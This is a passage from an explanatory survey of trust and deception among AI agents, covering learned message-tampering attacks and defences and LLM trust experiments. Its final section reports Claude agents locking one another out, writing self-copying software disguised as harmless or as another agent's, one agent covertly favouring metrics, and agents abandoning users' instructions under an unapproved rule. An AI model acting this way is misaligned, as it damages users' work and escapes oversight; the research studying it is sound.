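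Two other results from groups of three suggest that more cooperation doesn't always mean better communication. When all three agents were uncertain and had the model, messages brought their contribution rates to between 73 and 82 per cent in every game, whether or not contributing was worthwhile. Their average earnings rose only from 10.40 to 10.47 coins. When all three were fully informed, they had nothing to learn from each other about the factor, yet messages cut contributions from 95 to 33 per cent when the factor was 3.5. Average earnings over all the games fell from 11.03 to 8.56 coins. The incentive to listen may have made the agents respond to messages that told them nothing useful.

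### Learning which neighbours to ignore

An agent could protect itself by learning which agents to trust. Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022) tested this with a method they call RLTC in *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*. In their main tests, 16 agents on a square grid each had to settle on the value 1 instead of 0. Reliable agents started with the correct value 70 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the test. In each of 30 steps, every agent sent its value to its immediate neighbours, then adopted a value at random from its own and those it had received.

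Unreliable agents always sent 0, which can do a lot of damage. A reliable agent with four neighbours, one of them unreliable, has a one-in-five chance of copying the unreliable one at each step, so over 30 steps it will almost certainly do so at least once. It then passes the error on to others.

Under RLTC, each reliable agent keeps a yes-or-no trust setting for each neighbour and copies only from those it trusts. It starts each episode by trusting all of them and can change one setting per step. It earns 1 point if it and all its neighbours hold the correct value, and loses 1 point otherwise. Over 20,000 training episodes, it learns which settings to change.

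Fung and colleagues compared these agents with two fixed baselines, one in which agents trusted everybody and one, called the Oracle, in which agents knew from the start which neighbours were reliable and trusted only those. The share of reliable agents ranged from 25 to 100 per cent. RLTC agents held the correct value significantly more often than agents that trusted everybody, including when the unreliable agents sent 0 or 1 at random. The method's performance stayed similar on grids of up to 100 agents.

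The agents achieved this with surprisingly little trust. Reliable agents often ignored other reliable agents, and an agent often listened to a neighbour that ignored it. Fung and colleagues regard this lack of mutual trust as the method's main limitation. They attribute it to each agent learning alone, which makes it hard for two neighbours to start trusting each other at the same time.

The task also does little to penalise distrust. An agent that ignores everyone keeps its current value, and in the noisiest tests 70 per cent of reliable agents started with the correct one. If they had all ignored each other from the start, about 70 per cent would have been right throughout. Consensus here means only that everyone holds the same correct value, and agents can do that without listening to one another. In a task where most agents started out wrong, the same distrust would stop them from learning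 the truth.

General distrust would also explain why Fung and colleagues' RLTC agents judged their neighbours less accurately as the share of reliable neighbours rose to 75 per cent. An agent that ignores everybody misjudges only its reliable neighbours, so its accuracy falls as their share rises. However, the RLTC agents' accuracy rose again above 75 per cent.

The word "trust" may suggest more judgment than these agents have. An agent decides whether to change a setting based only on its current settings, not on what its neighbours have just sent. The unreliable agents also stayed in the same places throughout training and testing. Each agent could therefore learn that ignoring the neighbour on its left tends to help, but it couldn't notice during an episode that a neighbour had started sending errors.

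The reward may also have made learning harder. Fung and colleagues define it so that an agent earns a point only if all its neighbours hold the correct value, including unreliable ones, which never do. If the experiments followed that definition exactly, an agent with an unreliable neighbour would have lost a point at every step, whatever it did.

### Comparing what a sender does with what it reports

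South can also judge a message by watching what North does next. If North reports that its disk is full and then downloads a large file, South has a reason to doubt the report. This is an example of theory of mind, or working out what another agent knows or wants. Piazza and Behzadan (2023) used this idea in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* to check messages without extra training.

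In this system, each message contains what the sender claims to see. All the honest agents follow the same policy, so a receiver can work out what it would do if it saw those things. It then estimates how much worse the sender's actual action was than the best one. If the difference is small enough, it counts the action as consistent with the message. Each receiver starts by believing every sender with probability 1, and raises or lowers that probability as consistent or inconsistent actions accumulate.

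Piazza and Behzadan tested the check on Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task, with three honest agents and one self-interested agent that had learned to mislead them. They compared it with no defence and with a filter that learned what normal messages look like and rejected unusual ones. With the original team, the two defences performed about equally well.

The filter did worse after the honest agents had retrained alongside the liar, because retraining had changed their messages and the filter rejected many of them as unusual. The theory-of-mind check performed as well as before because it depends on whether messages fit actions, whatever code the agents use. The change in the honest agents' messages also suggests that the teams in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment may have recovered partly by changing their code.

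The check wrongly rejected honest agents more often than it accepted the liar, and Piazza and Behzadan describe it as prone to distrust. But these are counts of errors, not error rates. Honest agents outnumbered the liar three to one, so a check that was equally accurate about both would have shown the same pattern.

Some of these false alarms may occur because an agent's best action depends on the messages it has received as well as on what it sees. An honest agent that acts on a message from a third agent can therefore look inconsistent to a receiver that considers only the observation the agent reported.

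The check also requires receivers to see what senders do, know the policy an honest sender would follow, and be able to verify where senders are. The check would be hard to use between agents from different designers, because an honest partner with an unfamiliar policy would look like a liar.

### Finding and repairing altered messages

Rejecting a message also discards anything useful in it. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) instead built a filter to recover the original message. One network estimates the probability that each message has been altered, and a second estimates the original content of suspicious ones. They trained the filter with information about which messages an attacker had changed and what those messages contained before.

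The attacker was also a neural network. It took over one agent's messages and learned which changes would most reduce the team's reward, with a penalty for changing them too much. The agent continued to act as before, so that its behaviour would not reveal the attack. Xue and colleagues tested the attack and the defence on three existing communication systems, each with its own task.

In the first task, three predators had to work together to catch prey on a grid. The learned attack reduced the team's score by 40 per cent in one version and 33 per cent in another, and the filter recovered most of the loss. In the second task, cars had to cross road junctions without colliding. In the easy version, the success rate was 99.9 per cent without an attack, 87.2 per cent with one, and 96.4 per cent with both the attack and the filter. In the hard version, the rates were 94.9, 88.8 and 93.2 per cent,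 but the margins of error are wide enough that the filter's improvement could be due to chance. The third task used battles from the video game StarCraft II, where the attack sharply reduced the team's win rate and the filter brought it back to 55 to 60 per cent.

These results come from an attacker that had stopped learning. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and let the attacker train against it, scores in the two predator tasks fell again, by about 30 and 20 per cent. They then trained a varied population of attackers and filters against one another. With the resulting defence, the team averaged 41.75 instead of 40.74 against a range of attackers in the first predator task, and 35.38 instead of 31.91 in the second. These gains are small compared with the losses a newly adapted attacker can cause.

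A repair network can only restore information that it can infer. If an attacker replaces the only report of a file's location, the damaged message may contain no clues to that location.

### Giving doubtful messages less weight

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, make this objection to repairing messages. They also doubt that an agent can sort messages cleanly into true and false, since a useful message has to contain something the receiver doesn't already know. Their system, ADMAC, gives each message a weight between 0 and 1 according to how well it fits the receiver's observations and memory.

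The agent first gives each action a score based on what it has seen itself. It then raises or lowers those scores in response to each message, scaling each change by the message's weight. It turns the totals into probabilities, so that an action with total score *v* has a probability proportional to *e*^*v*.

For example, suppose South's own observations give the left-hand server a score of 1 and the right-hand server a score of 0, so South would go left with a probability of 73 per cent. South then receives a message that, at full weight, would add 3 to the right-hand server's score and reduce the probability of going left to 12 per cent. If South has already searched the right-hand server and found nothing, ADMAC might give the message a weight of 0.2, and the probability would fall only to 60 per cent.

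Yu and colleagues trained the agents with honest partners and clean messages. They then altered two thirds of the messages, half of them randomly and half to mislead, and trained a separate network to estimate each message's reliability. They counted a message as reliable if it favoured the action the agent would most likely have chosen without interference. Because this criterion measures usefulness rather than honesty, an honest message can count as unreliable if it points the receiver towards a worse action, and an altered message can count as reliable.

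The tests of ADMAC used three tasks, each with five agents that had to find food, prey or treasure. Attackers altered up to 30 per cent of messages, using one method that added random noise and three that searched for harmful changes. ADMAC performed better overall than a system with no defence, a system trained under attack, and one that followed the consensus of all the messages it received.

The consensus system performed poorly even when nobody interfered with its messages. Following the majority protects an agent from a few liars, but it also discards anything that only one agent knows.

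Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC also has trouble with exclusive information. In the treasure task, only one agent could see each treasure, and that agent needed others to collect it. ADMAC's reliability estimates were least accurate in this task, with a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.76, compared with 0.90 and 0.86 in the food task. If recall here is the share of reliable messages that ADMAC identified as reliable, it missed about one in five in the treasure task and one in ten in the food task.

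### Random damage and deliberate deception

A team that copes well with random noise in its messages can still be easy to deceive. Early in the training of Xue and colleagues' attacker, its changes to messages were close to random noise, and the predators' scores did not obviously fall. The scores fell substantially once the attacker had learned which changes altered other agents' decisions. Random noise was also the weakest of the four attacks that Yu and colleagues tested. They note that TMC, a 2020 system that was among the first designed to make learned communication robust, protects only against random noise and random message loss.

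The usual remedies for random damage depend on errors being unrelated to each other and to the receiver's decision. Sending a message three times, as suggested earlier for a channel that loses messages, does not protect South if North is lying, because South receives the same lie three times.

A defence against deception can also go wrong when the channel is noisy. If a channel garbles one message in five, and every garbled message conflicts with what the sender does, an honest sender will fail a check like Piazza and Behzadan's 20 per cent of the time. A receiver that treats each failure as evidence of lying will gradually stop believing that sender. But if the receiver allows for the noise, as Hutter's program does with accidental defections, a sender whose messages all arrive intact can lie in at least one message in five and keep the receiver's trust.

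The experiments provide less evidence for this second kind of failure. ADMAC was trained on both random and deliberate changes and coped well with both in testing. Including both in training therefore seems sensible, provided the designer also tests the defence against each kind separately, because a single average over both can hide that a defence works against only one.

### Trust based on results instead of messages

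These defences all date from 2024 or earlier, and each protects small networks trained for a particular task. A more recent method avoids false messages by not using messages at all. *In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) introduced Emergent Trust Learning, which adds a trust score to an existing learning agent and updates the score based on that agent's own outcomes.

The score, *T*, runs from −1 to 1. After each step it changes by

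α*s* − β*d* + γ(*T̄* − *T*)

where *s* measures how favourable the latest outcome was, *d* measures harm or unfairness, and *T̄* is a long-run average of the score. The constants α, β and γ set how strongly the agent responds to each. When trust is high and conditions are stable, the agent mostly relies on what it has learned. When trust fluctuates, it experiments more.

In one test, agents harvested resources that needed time to recover. Over 30 runs, agents with trust scores got in each other's way less and left more resources on the map than the same kind of agents without trust scores. The score also controls how much an agent experiments, so this comparison can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of experimenting more or less.

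Another test placed four agents on the floors of a tower, and a platform carried four units of food down from the top. Each agent could take up to two units, so greedy agents near the top could starve those below. Chen and colleagues report high survival rates, and cooperation returned even after long periods when agents had to be greedy. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, agents using the method kept cooperating with partners that reciprocated and avoided long-term exploitation by defectors.

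Nobody can lie to such an agent through a message channel, but the agent also can't tell who is to blame for a bad result. If the platform reaches the bottom floor empty, the agent there becomes less trusting without knowing which of the three agents above took too much. This hardly matters in the tower, because the agents change floors at random between runs. It would matter a great deal for North and South, because a missing file lowers the score whether North withheld it or the network failed. After several network failures, the method could make South suspicious of an honest partner.

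### Honest partners that agents ignored

In two of these experiments, agents behaved as if they distrusted honest partners. Fung and colleagues' reliable agents often ignored reliable neighbours, and Piazza and Behzadan's check rejected messages from honest teammates. The filter they used for comparison also rejected honest messages after the team had retrained, because it wrongly classified the team's new code as a sign of interference.

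The experiments with ADMAC and with Xue and colleagues' filter mainly show agents discounting or repairing harmful messages. Both defences probably treated some honest messages as harmful, but team scores don't show how many. A false alarm does less harm in Xue and colleagues' system than in ADMAC, because they trained the repair network to return honest messages unchanged. In the experiments by Blumenkamp and Prorok and by Orzan and colleagues, the agents instead trusted messages too much.

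None of these experiments shows mutual suspicion, in which each agent's distrust seems to confirm the other's. Two of Fung and colleagues' agents can ignore each other, but neither can detect this, so neither can retaliate. Piazza and Behzadan's check could in principle produce mutual suspicion. An honest agent that stops listening to a teammate may then act differently, look inconsistent to others, and lose their trust. Testing this would require running the check in a team with no liar and seeing whether the agents' trust in one another declines.

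## Measuring trust and suspicion in teams of language models

Unlike the small networks in the previous section, a language model can be asked directly whether it trusts a teammate, but its answer is a poor guide to what it will do. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) established a relationship between two copies of a model, for example through small talk or instructions describing a long collaboration. They then measured one copy's trust with a questionnaire, investment games, and a test of whether the other copy could change its mind. Across the methods of establishing the relationship, questionnaire scores had either little correlation or a strongly negative one with the other two measures. The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced.

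A statement of trust is cheap talk. Paying to check a teammate's work is better evidence, because the agent gives up something it could have kept, and if it doesn't check it risks relying on a wrong answer. (Coins matter to a language model only through its instructions, so this assumes that the model is trying to do well in the game.)

Some models check often no matter who they are working with. To separate this habit from distrust, a tester can compare each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games.

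### The escape-room experiment

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) used both ideas in a game where four agents, A, B, C and D, need a four-part password to escape. Each agent has an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. For the other three puzzles, it sees which agents endorse an answer, but not the answer itself.

In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees all the surviving agents, who keep their remaining coins. A wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Dead agents score nothing.

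A, B and C were copies of the model under test, while D followed a script that made its answer wrong in certain games. As in the stag hunt with corrupted reports, nobody told the agents about the errors. They could infer the errors only when a volunteer died or when an agent checked D's puzzle and got a different answer.

Chen tested six models. Each played 5 series of games with a D that was always right, 10 series of 11 games for each of five patterns of failure, and at least 50 separate games without memory. In the series, agents carried a running summary from one game to the next. The table shows the average total number of checks the three copies made per game, excluding games in which D was wrong.

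| Model | No memory | D always right | Change | D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

Four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent when D was reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-5.4-mini, whose reduction is statistically significant in the main table but not in the appendix on methods.

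These totals include checks on A, B and C, so the reduction may partly reflect something other than trust in D. Over several games, agents could also learn that the puzzles are easy and that volunteering at once works. One Opus agent said it didn't check because of "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern", which describes the whole team, not D alone.

Chen replies that the puzzles were equally easy in every condition, but how often the models checked depended on D's record. That is true of most of the models, but Sonnet checked as often after D had failed in the first game as when D never failed, and it aimed the same share of its checks at D in both cases. It made more checks in total only when D failed in the middle of the series.

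Memory can also change behaviour in ways that depend little on one partner's record. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that language-model agents cooperate less when they can recall more of the past. A useful extra baseline would be agents that remember earlier games but meet a new D in each one.

### Who the agents suspected

GPT-5.1 aimed 7 per cent of its checks at agent D when it had no memory, and 48 per cent after D had failed in the first game. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 3 to 28 per cent. The shares for Opus and Sonnet stayed close to 25 per cent. Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini concentrate their checks on the agent that failed, while the Claude models recheck the whole team, including agents that made no mistake.

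For Opus, this conclusion depends on the comparison with memoryless agents. Multiplying its total checks by the share aimed at D gives about 0.16 checks on D per game when D was always right and 0.52 after one failure. Its checks on the other agents rose from about 1.17 to 1.59. Opus became warier of innocent teammates, but nearly half of its extra checks went to D. Spreading the checks may also have been sensible, since a volunteer's death doesn't show which part of the password was wrong.

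When D failed in the first two games, both Claude models aimed more than half of their later checks at D.

| D was wrong in | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share aimed at D | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No game | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| Game 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
| Games 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |
| Games 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
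| Games 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |
| Games 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 59% | 2.15 | 45% |

The agents were much more suspicious of D after failures in games 1 and 2 than after failures in games 1 and 5, even though the second pattern includes a more recent failure. The total number of checks was almost the same, so the clustering changed whom the agents checked.

The effect is less regular than Chen suggests. Opus aimed a smaller share of checks at D after failures in games 4 and 5 than after failures in games 1 and 5. This may be partly because the average for the first pattern includes three games in which D had not yet failed. But in games 9 to 11, Opus still aimed a smaller share of checks at D if the two adjacent failures had come in the middle (39 per cent) than if they had come at the start (55 per cent), as if D's early good record still counted. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the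 opposite. GPT-5.1 aimed 92 per cent of checks at D after failures in the middle and 82 per cent after failures at the start, and Gemini aimed 43 and 21 per cent. These differences between models are tentative because there were only ten series per pattern.

An agent that merely counted D's failures would react slightly more strongly to a cluster, though Chen argues otherwise, because two early failures count against D for more of the series. If such an agent starts as though it had seen one success and one failure, its estimate of D's failure rate averages 42 per cent when D fails in games 1 and 2, and 39 per cent when D fails in games 1 and 5. That gap is much too small to explain Sonnet's 57 and 24 per cent.

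Chen suggests that the agent combines two adjacent failures in its summary into a story about an unreliable D. Agents may also have identified D as the source more easily when a password failed twice in a row. An experimenter could test this by telling the agents after each game whether D had been wrong.

### Why constant checking was fatal

GPT-5.1 earned the most in all six conditions, from 3.80 coins per agent per game with a reliable D to 2.60 when D failed three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash always earned the least, between 0.69 and 1.17. The ranking of the other models depended on how D behaved. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.79 with a reliable D but only 1.92 when D failed in the first two games, while Sonnet fell from 3.08 to 2.71.

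In the series where D sometimes failed, 44 per cent of Flash agents survived, compared with 84 per cent of GPT-5.1 agents. Of the Flash deaths, 99 per cent happened because nobody volunteered. A check uses up an agent's move, so if every agent checks in the same round, one of them dies.

This result depends heavily on the rules. Suppose all four agents are alive and one expects nobody else to volunteer. If it waits, it has a one-in-four chance of dying. If it volunteers a password that it thinks is right with probability *q*, its chance of dying is 1 − *q*. Volunteering is safer when *q* is above 75 per cent, and it may also free the team. More checking would be worthwhile if a wrong password killed everyone, or if agents could check and volunteer in the same round.

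Flash would have done badly even with fewer deaths, because its agents spent nearly half their coins. If they had survived as often as GPT-5.1's agents, they would have earned about 1.8 coins a game instead of 0.9, still well short of GPT-5.1's 2.9.

An agent that trusted everybody would also usually have been right to, because D was right in at least 8 of every 11 games and never failed after game 5. Chen acknowledges that the payoffs are specific to this game, and that simple arithmetic and a scripted partner may not represent other teams. The code and logs are public, so the experiment is easy to repeat with different rules.

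### One liar among four scouts

A test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) examines the opposite mistake. A listener makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts report on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

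Overlapping reports can expose the liar. When two scouts disagree about the speed of a road, either could be wrong, but a third report can show which one is. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averages all the reports, and the other ignores a scout once its reports have contradicted those of two others.

Accuracy on the routes fell as the liar lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Newer Claude models generally closed more of the gap in accuracy between trusting everyone and knowing who lies. Anthropic reports how accurate the decisions were, but not how often listeners disbelieved an honest scout. A model that scored well on this test could therefore still be too suspicious in other settings.

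### One member with the decisive fact

Anthropic's second test uses a "hidden profile", a design from social psychology in which the facts every member knows favour the wrong choice, and the facts that reveal the right one are divided among the members. In each episode, four copies of the same model discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes.

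A majority of agents in Mythos 5 groups voted for the better option in about 85 per cent of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Four agents voting at random would reach a majority for the better option 31 per cent of the time, so most of these groups gained little or nothing from their discussion.

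Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found the same problem in models from other companies. In one of their 65 tasks, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has hotels and supplies and that a bridge leads there. Only one agent knows that the river has almost reached the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.

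Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 per cent. On three of the tasks, human groups were also less accurate after discussion (39 per cent) than people who had all the facts (60 per cent). *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that human groups spend much more time on facts they share than on facts only one member knows.

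A group can fail this test because members don't believe the decisive fact or because nobody mentions it. Li and colleagues separated these causes by making every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4 to 93 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 98 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These agents accepted the facts once they heard them, so they had failed mainly because they didn't share them. Anthropic didn't separate the two causes, so its low scores don't show that Claude models disbelieve one another.

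### Why more scepticism can backfire

Anthropic argues, without having tested it, that making a model more sceptical would help it with the lying scout but make the hidden-profile test harder.

Suppose the shared facts leave an agent 80 per cent sure that option A is better than option B. A colleague then reports a new fact favouring B. An honest colleague would always report it if B were better, and 5 per cent of the time if A were. A liar would report it either way. If the agent thinks the colleague is 90 per cent likely to be honest, its belief in B rises from 20 to 63 per cent and it changes its mind. At 70 per cent, its belief in B rises only to 43 per cent and it stays with A. A warning that lowers its confidence in everybody from 90 to 70 per cent would protect it from a liar but also make it reject an honest colleague's decisive fact.

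Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, measured such a trade-off. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, tried to find a safe download, avoid a scam or choose a safe code change. GPT-5 played an adviser that was either helpful or malicious. In one version, the instructions warned that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. In another, the model estimated the value of the advised action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a formula combined this estimate with the model's own choice.

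| Safeguard | Success with malicious advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Separate evaluation | 67% | 74% |

Without an adviser, the models succeeded about 71 per cent of the time. The warning raised success by 18.1 percentage points when the advice was malicious and lowered it by 15.6 when the advice was helpful, so it improved results overall only if more than 46 per cent of advisers were malicious. For the separate evaluation, that threshold was 32 per cent. Robinson and colleagues say that this method largely keeps the benefit of good advice, but it kept less than 3 of the 20 points that good advice had added, so a model that ignored every adviser would have done about as well.

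Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, found a similar pattern when users rather than other agents challenged a model's answers. They told three models to change an answer only for reasons that still held when re-examined. With this instruction, when users claimed authority, the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B gave in to wrong users fell from 97 to 11 per cent, but the rate at which it accepted correct challenges also fell, from 99 to 38 per cent. GPT-6 Luna gave in less often to both wrong and correct users and became no better at telling them apart.

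The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. Dissent can help a group that would otherwise agree before its members have shared all the facts. When Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to dissent in the hidden-profile tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 23 to 49 per cent, while that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups fell from 89 to 31 per cent.

An agent could also handle both tests by losing trust in a colleague only after that colleague contradicts others. It could then catch the lying scout, who contradicts what others report about the same road, and still listen to the colleague with the decisive fact, because a new fact usually contradicts no one else's report.

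### How to measure calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated if an agent relies on a partner as much as the partner's reliability and the costs justify. If a check costs *k* and always finds an error, and a missed error costs *L*, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above *k*/*L*. For example, if a check costs 1 coin and a missed error costs 10, an agent should check a partner only if the partner is wrong more than 10 per cent of the time. The value of *k* should also reflect any delay the check causes, which could be fatal in the escape room.

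A large drop in checking is neither good nor bad in itself. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) makes this point about Chen's study and similar work, which don't show whether agents act rationally on what they learn about a partner. A tester can examine this by raising the price of a check until the agent stops paying. An agent that stops at 2 coins when an error costs 10 is acting as if its partner were wrong 20 per cent of the time.

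The agent should meet several scripted partners, with and without memory of earlier games:

| Partner | What the tester learns |
|---|---|
| Always reliable | Whether trust forms, and how many needless checks remain |
| New in every game | How memory affects checking apart from this partner's record |
| Fails once, then stays reliable | How long suspicion lasts |
| Fails twice, in a row or far apart | Whether the pattern matters as well as the number |
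| Lies at a fixed rate throughout | How much deception the agent misses |
| Reliable for a long time, then lies | How slowly the agent gives up trust it has formed |

The last partner matters because learning whom to trust makes a model vulnerable to choosing the wrong peer. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) trained models to identify a reliable peer from past interactions, and their accuracy fell sharply when they chose wrongly.

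For every partner, the tester should record two error rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of true reports that the agent rejects, and the missed-deception rate is the share of false reports that it accepts. Signal detection theory, which Basta and colleagues used, combines them into a measure of how well the agent tells true from false:

*d*′ = *z*(share of false reports rejected) − *z*(share of true reports rejected)

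where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. An agent that rejects 80 per cent of false reports and 20 per cent of true ones has a *d*′ of 1.68. One that rejects 95 per cent of false reports and 48 per cent of true ones has a *d*′ of 1.70. The second agent catches more lies, but almost entirely because it is more suspicious of everyone. If a new instruction produces this kind of change, the tester should describe it as added scepticism and not as better judgment. Needless checks on true reports belong in a separate count, because an agent may check a report and then accept it.

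To see whom an agent suspects, the tester should measure how often it checks each partner, as well as each partner's share of its checks. In Chen's experiment, when partner D was always right, D's share of GPT-5.1's checks doubled from 7 to 14 per cent, but the number of checks on D fell from about 0.20 to 0.06 per game.

Suspicion has ended when the agent checks its partner no more often than it would if that partner had never failed. The tester should count the games from the last failure to that point, and compare different patterns of failure at the same number of games after the last failure. If a series ends before the agent has recovered, this count is only a minimum for how long the suspicion lasts.

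When testing a group that shares information, the tester should run each task once normally and once with every agent forced to disclose its facts. If accuracy stays low in the second run, the agents disbelieve the facts or fail to use them.

A scripted partner never reacts to being checked, so these measurements cannot detect mutual suspicion. To detect it, the tester has to replace the script with a second model, let each agent see how often the other checks its work, and test whether more checking by one leads to more checking by the other.

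## Testing agents that do not know their instructions conflict

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which every agent was a language model that could react to the others, so they could make each other suspicious. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a machine they shared, but each copy was told to use a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go.

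Anthropic got the idea for this test from behaviour it had seen in real use. It did not tell the agents about each other, let them work for four hours, and ran 120 episodes with each model. The models included Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

All the models soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They blocked one another's access and wrote increasingly aggressive software to undo the others' work. Some of this software could copy itself, and some agents disguised theirs as something harmless or as another agent's.

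### How interference becomes a feud

Suppose North is moving the program to Rust and South is moving it to TypeScript. North installs its version, which replaces South's. South finds its version gone and reinstalls it, which removes North's. Neither has meant any harm so far. When South's version disappears again, South blocks whatever keeps replacing it. North now faces a deliberate obstacle, so it looks for a way around it and blocks South in return.

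By this point, each agent is right that the other is deliberately obstructing it and wrong only about the motive, since the other is also just following a user's instructions. This is mutual suspicion as defined earlier, but unlike the cascades that began with noise, it involved no misfired actions or lost messages, so more reliable equipment wouldn't have prevented it.

Careful reasoning doesn't help if South's list of possibilities leaves out the true explanation, as in the earlier example of a partner missing from the list. Suppose South at first thinks a technical fault is 95 per cent likely and a saboteur 5 per cent. A fault would remove a newly installed version 10 per cent of the time, and a saboteur would do so 90 per cent of the time. After three disappearances in a row, South is 97 per cent sure it faces a saboteur.

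Suppose South had also given a 20 per cent chance to a colleague with a different assignment, and divided the other 80 per cent between fault and saboteur in the same proportions as before. A colleague would replace South's version as often as a saboteur would. After three disappearances, South would put the chance of a colleague at 83 per cent and of a saboteur at 17 per cent. Further disappearances wouldn't help South decide between those two, so it would need other evidence, such as a note from the colleague.

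An agent may also use force without believing that another agent is a saboteur. In one episode, a Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the other two agents and called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues." It then weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four kinds by how they ended. An episode ended by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter some other way. The fourth kind was episodes that never settled.

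Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of their 120 episodes.

In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce only after one had won by locking out the others and then given them back their access. Anthropic concludes that the ability to resolve these conflicts does not simply improve with a model's other abilities, since a more capable agent can also use force sooner. A tester who records only the final outcome would count such an episode as a success, even though a real user could have lost hours of work during the lockout. Testers should also record when the first lockout happened, how many there were and what damage remained afterwards.

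### How the agents recognised the conflict

The agents shared a history of changes to the code. Each change came with a short note, called a commit message, that all the agents could read. Many of the agents that made peace used these notes, or text files left on the shared machine, to explain their instructions and apologise. They removed their harmful software and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

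These notes weren't binding, and a saboteur could have written them too. But the agent receiving one could compare it with the sender's actions, much as Piazza and Behzadan's check did. An agent that says it is moving the program to Rust is easier to believe if it has written thousands of lines of Rust than if it has only deleted things. Removing its own harmful software is also more convincing than apologizing, because the agent gives up a means of attack. Anthropic didn't test which of these signs persuaded the agents.

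A record like this is reliable only if readers can tell who wrote what. An agent could turn two innocent colleagues against each other by disguising software as another agent's.

### What the agents still had to settle

Learning the others' motives didn't make the three assignments compatible. Suppose an agent gains 9 points if its own language is in use at the end, and each loses 1 point if they fight. If they draw lots, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, for an average of 3 points. If they fight with equal odds, each averages 2. All three therefore do better on average by drawing lots, but two of them still end up with nothing.

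An agent prefers to fight if it expects to win with a probability above 4/9 (about 44 per cent). Being first to lock out the others could easily raise its chances above that, so the agents have a reason to strike early even if none of them suspects malice. Suspecting malice makes a fight more likely, because an agent won't expect a saboteur to honour the result of a draw.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead agreed to hold a tournament, comparing how well the program performed in each language and letting the winner take over the code. In one of these, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and conceded gracefully.

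The tournament ended the fight, but two agents dropped what their users had asked for, under a rule no user had approved. A user might have wanted TypeScript because the company's programmers know it, which a speed test would not measure. An evaluation that scores only whether the conflict ended peacefully would give these agents full marks.

### What the experiment leaves open

Running 120 episodes shows fairly precisely how each model handles this task. The results are much weaker evidence about other tasks, because Anthropic designed this one to produce a conflict. Anthropic also tested only its own models and doesn't report how often similar conflicts happen in real use.

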